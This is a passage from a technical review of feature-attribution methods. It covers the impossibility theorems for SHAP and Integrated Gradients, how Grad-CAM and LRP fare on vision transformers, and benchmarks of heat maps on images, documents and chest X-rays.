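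The way a benchmark alters features can decide which attribution method wins. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. For each method, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. A method may therefore win on many datasets because the benchmarks all remove features in the same way.

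### Integrated gradients, completeness and linearity

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. The score is the average gradient on the line from the baseline b to the input x, multiplied by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. For the output min(x, 1) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This matches the occlusion score, while the plain gradient at x = 2 is 0 and misses the effect.

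Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that Integrated Gradients and SHAP share.

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. For SHAP, this is the property that Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. The separate functions can be curved.

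Integrated Gradients is complete only if the model is smooth enough along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,1), x₁ equals x₂ all along this line, so the gradient does not exist at any point on it.

Completeness and linearity together fully determine the scores for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. The score of feature *j* must be fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. This score depends on the values of fⱼ at the input and at the baseline, which may be far from the input, but not on whether fⱼ is rising or falling at the input.

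### How opposite models get the same score

If a model has one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, every complete attribution method must give that feature the score f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| 1.25x up to 0.8, then constant at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − 0.25x up to 0.8, then x | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the output is the chance of getting a loan. The feature has the same score in the first three models, but a small increase in it raises the applicant's chance in the first, lowers it in the second and has no effect in the third. In the fourth model the score is zero, even though every small change in the feature changes the output. A small neural network can represent any of the four.

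Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any two behaviours a user might want to distinguish. The user picks a feature, a window around its current value and two possible behaviours inside the window, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest chance among all models with the second. For any complete and linear method,

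specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. The scores do not allow anything better.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously within the window, the baseline to put some weight outside it, and the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the window with straight pieces outside. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. The proof generalises the table above. For any behaviour inside the window and any score, it shows how to construct a model with both by adjusting the straight pieces until the baseline average gives that score. Two models with opposite behaviour inside the window can therefore have the same score, so no rule for interpreting scores can tell them apart.

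The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one. Bilodeau and colleagues showed the stronger result that complete and linear scores can fail in the window the user asked about.

### Three end tasks

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to three tasks. The simplest is to determine whether the output responds to a very small change in a feature. The plain gradient works if the change is small enough, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because their scores also depend on the distant baseline. The second is to detect a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, by checking whether the output stays constant or moves by at least some amount ε. The third is recourse, which here means determining whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output on average.

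They give a medical example of the risk. Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The fourth model in the table shows why this inference is invalid in general. The theorem does not formally cover rules that can only be on or off, because they do not vary continuously. But such a rule can still have a Shapley value of zero if it helps in some combinations with other rules and does equal harm in others.

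A theorem about the worst model in a class might not matter for typical models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple family axⁿ − x, where a is random, and found that for suitable baselines the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and scored features for 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output.

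SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases, and users could not tell from the scores which cases those were. On images, every method was close to guessing. The tabular results are good evidence that the problem affects ordinary trained networks. The image results are harder to interpret because each question concerned a single pixel, while people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

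### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task first and then completing it by running the model on suitable inputs. An analyst can distinguish the first two models in the table by raising the feature from 1 to 1.1, which raises the output to 1.1 in one model and lowers it to 0.9 in the other.

They also calculated the cost of this approach for detecting a spurious feature. The analyst picks *n* random values of the feature within a distance δ and runs the model on each. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and ε is the smallest change worth detecting. The test never raises a false alarm, and by their formula its chance of detecting a real dependence is

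1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. If the watermark covers ten pixels that can vary together, reaching a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force test is practical for a small watermark but not for every pixel in a photograph at once.

The formula also requires a value for L, because if the output can change arbitrarily fast, a narrow spike could fall between any finite number of test points. Direct queries avoid the problem with complete and linear scores, but a guarantee still requires knowing something about the model in advance.

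### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined how much prior knowledge an explanation needs. They start with all the models a reader considers possible and keep those that give the observed output at x₀. From these, they keep only the models that would receive the same explanation. The explanation is non-trivial if this last step removes at least one model. It is informative if the remaining set is also less complex than before.

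Their measure of complexity, called Rademacher complexity, is the ability of a set of functions to fit random labels. Draw *n* random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and find the function in the set that maximises

(1/n) Σ labelᵢ × f(xᵢ)

The complexity is the average of this maximum over many draws. If the set fits random labels as well after the explanation as before, the reader has, in this sense, learned nothing about how the model behaves at other inputs.

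| What the reader knows about the model | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes, it determines the whole model |
| It is linear except for tiny wiggles, which may be steep | No |
| It is a polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| It is a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients | Yes |
| Its gradient is bounded | No |
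| Its gradient is bounded and cannot change quickly | Yes |

Among polynomials of any degree, a gradient of 1 at x₀ is non-trivial because it rules out every polynomial with a different gradient there. But whatever labels the other points receive, some polynomial with this gradient fits them as well as one whose gradient is unrestricted.

Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most β per unit change in the feature. Increasing the feature by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.1, give or take β × 0.1²/2. If β is 2, the output rises by between 0.09 and 0.11. If β is 2,000, the output could fall by as much as 9.9 or rise by as much as 10.1. The gradient is therefore reliable in Bilodeau's simplest task for small enough changes, but how small they have to be depends on β, which cannot be calculated from the gradient at the input.

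SHAP has a similar limit, although its scores depend on outputs across much of the input space. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. It is informative about trees with a known maximum depth, provided the complexity measure uses enough points.

They call their results a mathematical rejection of the idea that any model can be explained, and doubt that current local explanations are adequate under the European Union's AI Act. Their examples suggest a narrower conclusion. If a model is a sum of separate deep trees, one per feature, SHAP is not informative by their definition, yet it recovers exactly what each feature contributed relative to its average. A lender who wants to know how much income contributed to one applicant's score therefore gets the right answer. An applicant who learns that $1,000 less debt would have secured the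 loan can act on that even if it reveals little about other applicants. The definition measures what a reader can infer about the model's behavior on other inputs, which matters to an auditor but not to everyone who asks for an explanation.

Günther and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the developer supplies the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They proved that this explanation is informative for any differentiable model with a bounded gradient. The developer would still have to show that the limit holds, which may be difficult for a large network.

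### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers, considered what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again. They list three properties that people might want from a ranking of features by overall importance:

- Faithful: it ranks one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
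- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

Suppose two columns in a table, x₁ and x₂, are nearly identical. One training run produces a model that outputs x₁, and another produces one that outputs x₂. Their predictions almost always match, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so it can be faithful to both only if it does not rank either column above the other. The general proof uses the same argument and assumes only that training can produce models that rank correlated features in opposite orders.

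Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when correlated features are equally important. The core proof is easy to check by hand, and they verified it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their empirical claims need independent confirmation. In the preprint, they also misdescribe Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

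The result does not limit explanations of a single model. The ranking changes between training runs because the model has changed, and a faithful explanation should change too. An average over 25 models describes the training procedure, and may not describe the model that refused a particular applicant. The theorem is a useful warning to anyone who treats one model's ranking as a fact about the world. For example, a lender that retrains its model on the same data might find that its main stated reason for refusals switches from income to debt.

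### Whether a general method is still possible

The theorems rule out a single list of scores that answers every question about every model. Two models in the table above have the same score but opposite slopes, so nobody can recover the slope from that score. This counts against using SHAP or Integrated Gradients as an all-purpose explanation, but not against other general procedures. Bilodeau's theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. It also guarantees failure only for some model in a large class, and an analyst's own network may not be such a model.

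A general procedure could instead take the question as an input. Han and colleagues describe one in which the user chooses the class of simple models, the neighbourhood, the loss and how to alter the input. For |x| at x = 1, the same algorithm would give a slope of 1 to a user planning a change of up to 0.5 and about 0.37 to a user interested in the trend from −3 to 5. A user who wants only a few features in the explanation can add a penalty to the loss. Bilodeau's direct queries are also general, since they require only the model's inputs and outputs.

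One objection is that this makes the specification the hard part. It is easy to test whether the output changes when ten particular pixels change, but much harder to test whether the network recognises the tumour or something that tends to appear beside it, because someone has to decide which altered images would distinguish the two and then produce them. Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is simple. This principle can eliminate unsuitable methods, but it does not determine which neighbourhood matters to a radiologist.

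Users also do not always know what to ask. An analyst can test directly for a spurious feature only after suspecting it, and testing every combination of words would take far too many runs. Analysts can still use attribution scores to find candidates, then check them by deleting the word or changing the pixels and running the model again. In Ribeiro's newsgroup experiment, LIME flagged the word "Posting" without anyone having to suspect it first. A low score for a harmful feature is more dangerous than a high score for a harmless one, because the analyst may never test the harmful feature, while checking the harmless one would take only a few extra runs.

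## The same heat-map methods on different networks and data types

Bilodeau's theorem treats a network as a function, regardless of the layers inside it. Some heat-map methods depend on those layers because their formulas use the network's activations. The best known are Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Researchers developed both for convolutional networks, but many image models are now transformers. Researchers have also applied heat-map methods to three-dimensional scans, time series and documents, so there is now evidence on how well they work on other types of data.

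### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid, often 7 by 7, that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as fur, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last stack by its effect on the class score, then adds them up:

weightₖ = average over all grid positions p of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ(p)

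heat(p) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ(p))

Here Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map *k* at position *p*. Taking the maximum with 0 removes positions that count against the class. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, so each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

This calculation is exact if the network ends by averaging each feature map over the grid and taking a weighted sum of the averages, because a change in a feature map then has the same effect on the score at every position. In other networks, averaging the gradients can hide an effect. If the gradient for one feature map is +1 across the left half of the grid and −1 across the right half, the average is 0, and that feature map is left out of the heat map even though it affects the score. Grad-CAM also assumes that each grid position still describes the part of the photograph at that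 position.

A vision transformer can violate both assumptions. It cuts the photograph into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and uses attention to pass information between tokens. The original design takes the class score from an extra "class token" instead of an average over the grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to this design by arranging the patch tokens back into a grid. The tokens had to come from an earlier point in the network, because the final patch tokens do not affect the class score and so have a gradient of zero.

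### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes the class score backward one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share called its relevance, R. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer. The total relevance is conserved, meaning that it stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share absorbed by constants in the network.

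Other rules also conserve relevance but divide it differently. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α × (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β × (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The ⁺ keeps only positive contributions, and the ⁻ keeps only negative ones and drops their minus signs. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and two inputs that contributed 6 and −2. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 6 and −2. The αβ-rule gives 4 and 0 if α = 1 and β = 0, and 8 and −4 if α = 2 and β = 1. All three pairs add up to 4, so conservation alone does not determine the explanation.

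Both rules assume that each layer computes weighted sums with fixed weights. Transformers have two kinds of layer that don't work this way. Layer normalisation rescales a token using the mean and spread of its own numbers, and attention uses weights that the network recalculates for each photograph. Both kinds of layer break conservation under the ordinary rules.

### The rules that AttnLRP added for attention

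Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024 to extend LRP to transformers. An attention layer gives each token a query, a key and a value, and combines them in three steps:

Z = QKᵀ/√d

A = softmax(Z)

O = AV

The matrix Z holds a raw score for each pair of tokens, and *d* is the length of a query. Softmax turns each row of Z into positive weights that add up to 1. The output O is the weighted average of the values.

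The first difficulty is that AV multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the photograph. Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, and the product has a relevance of 4. Treating the weight as fixed assigns all 4 units to the value, while treating the value as fixed assigns all 4 to the weight. Doing both would assign 8 units, twice the relevance available. AttnLRP assigns 2 units to each, and it splits relevance between queries and keys in the same way.

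The second difficulty is the softmax, which is not a weighted sum. AttnLRP replaces it with its tangent at the current input, which is linear, and applies the ordinary rule to that. For one row of the attention matrix, the formula that Nishankar and colleagues give simplifies to

relevance of Zⱼ = Zⱼ × (relevance of Aⱼ − Aⱼ × total relevance of the row)

Suppose a row has raw attention scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the first raw score gets 1 × (2 − 0.73 × 2) = 0.54 and the second gets 0. The rest goes to the tangent's constant term. Adding 1 to both raw scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become 1.08 and −0.54. Two networks that always give the same output can therefore get different explanations.

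Some other transformer rules hold the attention weights fixed and pass relevance only through the values. They therefore show only which patches supplied the content, given those weights. *Playing the Network Backward* takes this approach with a modified αβ-rule, and reports that it located objects in a vision transformer better than every method it was compared with, including some designed for transformers. The developers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that an older rule can work on a transformer if it is suitably adapted.

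AttnLRP's published rules cover standard softmax attention, but many newer vision transformers use other kinds of attention. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformers and could apply AttnLRP as published to only one. The software would have run on the other six with generic rules, but they left those results out because a poor score could have been due to the generic rules rather than AttnLRP.

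### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues kept the photographs and the evaluation the same and changed only the network. They used 1,000 photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, and each method explained the class that the network predicted. The 13 methods were:

- six based on gradients: the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP
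- Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++
- two that use attention: AttnLRP and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers
- three that alter the input: occlusion, LIME and RISE

VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their mean.

The main test was a pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the hottest pixel of its heat map falls inside the rectangle around the object. The objects were large and mostly central, so a random point scored 0.61. A random map would score 0.18 on a stricter measure, the share of the heat that falls within the object's exact outline.

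| Network | How it combines information | Grad-CAM, pointing | VarGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all patches | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
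| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Linear attention is a form of attention that omits the softmax and takes less compute. On EfficientViT-B2, the larger network that uses it, Grad-CAM's pointing score was lower than that of a random point.

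Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1 and shuffled ones about 0. The correlation between the rankings for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for much of the reordering. Without them, the average correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. The nine remaining methods need only the network's outputs or the gradient at the input, so they make fewer assumptions about the network's layers. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against using architecture-specific methods on other networks than against carrying over rankings in general.

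LIME scored at least 0.80 for pointing on every network, the highest minimum among the methods that ran on all eight. SmoothGrad had the best average rank. AttnLRP scored 0.83 on ViT-B/16, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad. LIME took about 1.5 seconds per explanation, SmoothGrad about 0.02 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds.

### Method, measure or setting

A method can rank lower on a new network because it fails there, because the measure is misleading, or because nobody adapted the method's settings. The benchmark has examples of all three.

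Grad-CAM's result on EfficientViT looks like a failure of the method rather than a sign that the network relies on the background, because VarGrad put 57% of its heat on the object in the same network. Nishankar and colleagues found that the final activations were spread more evenly across the grid than in Swin-B, and they attribute this to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. They measured the spread on only 20 photographs, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, which also mixes information from all patches.

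They have a more detailed explanation for Grad-CAM++, which scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of gradients with weights that involve a division. When every patch affects every other, the terms in the denominator can nearly cancel, so a slight change in the image can alter the heat map enormously. If this is right, Grad-CAM++ should be unstable on ViT-B/16, which uses attention among all patches, and stable on Swin-B, which uses attention within windows. On a measure of how much a heat map changes when the image changes slightly, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 on ViT-B/16, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-B, the two methods scored 0.206 and 0.204. A few photographs account for most of the 17.18. In a rerun on 100 photographs, the median was 2.0 and the worst case was 523.

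The pointing game misleads in a different way. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, but only about half of its heat fell within the object's outline. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the pointing game, since VarGrad ties with it or beats it on five of the eight networks under the stricter measure. The results in the table are more mixed, because VarGrad already tied with or beat Grad-CAM on four of those five under the pointing game, and Grad-CAM keeps a clear lead on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S under both measures.

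Both measures also reward heat maps for finding the object, whether or not the network uses it. A faithful heat map for the smile classifier that relied on neckties would highlight the tie, and would score badly if the annotated object were the mouth. The benchmark included a direct test of faithfulness, which checks whether altering pixels with high scores changes the output more. Its results ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and the differences among the 11 methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The stability measure can also reward uninformative heat maps. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its heat maps were nearly uniform and its pointing score was 0.64, about the same as for a random point.

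The software and the choice of layer can matter as much as the network. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with their own minimal code, the average instability was 0.27 instead of 1.94. They used the standard layer for each network without searching for a better one, which might have improved Grad-CAM on EfficientViT. The benchmark therefore shows how the usual configuration performs, which may not be the best one.

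Nishankar and colleagues also point out that the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of size and design. The main results come from a single random seed. With only eight networks, the statistical test could detect only large differences. On pointing, it distinguished SmoothGrad only from the plain gradient and Gradient × Input. They still recommend Grad-CAM as a default for vision transformers without linear attention because it takes little computation. That is reasonable for finding objects, but no one in the study used the heat maps for a task, so the study provides no evidence that they are useful.

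### Images, volumes and point clouds

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) describes LATEC, a benchmark that varies the type of data as well as the network. It covers 17 methods and 20 measures. The data are ordinary images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface. Each data type has three datasets and three network designs, one of them a transformer. Several methods and measures were designed for flat images, so the researchers had to adapt them to three dimensions. They set each method's options by looking at sample heat maps, and found that most settings worked across datasets of the same type.

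The best method overall was Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP. It works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines drawn from real data. The analyst then doesn't have to invent one input that means "absent", which may help the method carry over to new kinds of data. This result is some of the best evidence for a general heat-map method, because the benchmark is so broad. None of the earlier studies that Klein and colleagues compared with their own had tested Expected Gradients.

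However, the result depends on the measures used. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, GradientSHAP's pointing scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.92, and it was significantly less stable than RISE. LATEC has 11 measures of faithfulness, six of stability and three of simplicity, but none of whether a heat map finds the object.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether measures of the same quality agree, by checking whether each method's ranks under different measures were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the measures agreed in most cases for Expected Gradients and Kernel SHAP. For occlusion, Gradient × Input and two other methods, they agreed in only about 27% of cases. Someone who used a single faithfulness measure could therefore rank occlusion high or low largely by chance. The amount of disagreement varied little across networks, datasets and data types, so the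 problem is not limited to one application.

Measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. LATEC's three simplicity measures agreed closely, and they rated Grad-CAM's heat maps as more complex than those of most other methods. Yet a viewer usually sees a Grad-CAM map as one smooth patch and a gradient map as a scatter of dots. The measures treat every pixel separately, so a few hundred scattered dots count as simpler than one patch of several thousand pixels. Klein and colleagues suspect that this approach worked for the tiny images on which researchers first tried the measures but doesn't work for larger ones.

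### Synthetic data with known answers

One way to avoid unreliable measures is to build data for which the right explanation is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) starts from computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. It defines the true importance of a part as the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. The models' training data included birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unnatural image, as it would with a real photograph.

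The researchers made three kinds of data. The first was black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second was time series, made by tracing each silhouette's outline and recording each point's distance from the centre, so removing a wing changes one stretch of the series. The third was an unrelated table with three columns, where a column's true importance is the change in output when its value falls by one step out of 100.

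They tested nine methods and measured the overlap between each explanation and the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
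| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives its scores from a rule-based surrogate. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP ran on all three kinds of data. No method was best on more than one kind, apart from near ties on the silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take this as support for Han's no-free-lunch theorem, but the three columns differ in more than the type of data.

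The plain gradient scored 0.980 on the table largely because the researchers defined true importance as the effect of a small step. In a smooth model, the gradient predicts that effect almost exactly, whereas Integrated Gradients concerns the much larger change from a baseline of zero. The gradient would lose this advantage if true importance were the effect of setting a column to zero. On silhouettes, where true importance was defined by removing a whole part, the gradient had no clear lead.

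Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 on time series mainly because of its settings. The researchers treated every time step as a separate feature, and a series could have up to 1,251 of them. Changing one step hardly affects the output, and the method can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The researchers note that their choice of background data may also have hurt Kernel SHAP. T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole windows of the series, scored 0.424 with the same background data. SHAP can therefore be useful for time series, but its users have to decide how to divide each series.

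The silhouette scores are too close and too variable to rank the methods. Integrated Gradients, for example, averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.430. LIME was last on overlap but first on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.932, while the plain gradient scored 0.500, the same as a random heat map. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored superpixels, which separated the bird from the background. That was enough for both to do well on the second measure, although neither divided importance correctly among the bird's parts.

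### Documents with text, layout and images

Scanned documents combine several kinds of data. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four transformer models on eight datasets. The models classified documents, labelled words such as the total on a receipt, and answered questions about a page. The most elaborate model, LayoutLMv3, uses the words, their order, their positions on the page and an image of the page.

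Saifullah and colleagues combined scores into whole words and image patches, so that a word the model splits into three tokens would not count three times. They also needed a separate baseline for each kind of data. They replaced part of the input with each candidate and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least, reasoning that a larger drop probably came from unnatural input. For LayoutLMv3, this test favoured a mask token for the words, zeros for their positions on the page and an average image for the picture of the page. The procedure is general and easy to repeat, but it could also favour a baseline that lowers accuracy only slightly because it leaves some of the information in place.

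A model that labels every word on a page makes many predictions, and each needs its own explanation. Occlusion can reuse the same altered pages for every prediction. On one set of forms with about 179 predictions per page, this reuse made occlusion up to 189 times faster.

On average over 17 measures, the most consistent methods were occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention, which uses the model's attention weights as scores. Occlusion was the most faithful. The simplest gradient methods were near the bottom on most measures. Kernel SHAP also did poorly on nearly everything except making its scores add up, probably because it had only 200 samples to cover hundreds or thousands of features. GradientSHAP, the winner in LATEC, was not among the top three.

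Occlusion's success supports a general approach, because occlusion is one of the oldest methods and needs only the model's outputs. But the comparison may have favoured it, since most of the faithfulness measures replaced words and patches with the same baselines that occlusion used. Han and colleagues found in their life-expectancy experiment that methods do better when the test alters features in the same way as the method.

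Some measures failed on documents too. One gives a score of 1 only if the output rises at every step as features are added from least to most important, and it was usually 0 because even slight noise breaks the pattern. Another gave nearly the same score to almost every method. But the faithfulness test that could not separate any methods in the August benchmark agreed well with several other measures on documents. This is probably because Nishankar and colleagues altered 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of a photograph, while Saifullah and colleagues altered between 20% and 60% of the words and patches.

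The three leading methods still produced conflicting results for the same model. When LayoutLMv3 classified business documents, raw attention placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image. Occlusion also favoured the image but gave some weight to text and layout, while Integrated Gradients assigned most importance to the text. A company deciding whether to drop the page images to save computing time would reach opposite conclusions from raw attention and Integrated Gradients. It could settle the question by replacing the images with a blank page and counting how many documents the model then misclassified.

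## Medical images: imported heat maps and purpose-built networks

Heat-map benchmarks mostly use photographs of one large object near the centre. A chest X-ray may contain a nodule a few millimetres wide, or a haze that spreads across both lungs with no clear edge. A heat map precise enough to locate the large object in a photograph can be too coarse for either of these.

Locating a lesion is also rarely enough to diagnose it. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a heat map over a vase, which explains why a network detected a vase but not why it classified the pattern as Roman rather than Asian. In mammography, a radiologist who finds a mass must still judge whether its edge is smooth, blurred or spiky. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy, so an estimate of 5% on its own leads to the same decision as one of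 95%. Most biopsies after screening find benign tissue, but wrongly skipping one can miss a cancer.

Medical datasets are often small, and the images carry traces of how hospitals made them. Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Developers hope heat maps will expose such shortcuts, and many also use the maps to show doctors where a disease is.

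### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and the other had boxes around pneumonia. The networks learned only to tell whether an image showed the disease. The researchers treated each heat map as a prediction of which pixels were diseased and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map and falls when the map misses diseased pixels or marks healthy ones.

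They averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images as a simple comparison that uses no information about the patient. They also trained separate networks directly on the outlines and boxes.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method (a smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
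| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline on both diseases. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease if the doctor needs to know where it is. Radiologists have to draw the outlines used to train that network, and developers use heat maps partly to avoid this expense.

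Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined the same images. The researchers scored seven heat-map methods and the second group against the reference, using the pointing game and overlap. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

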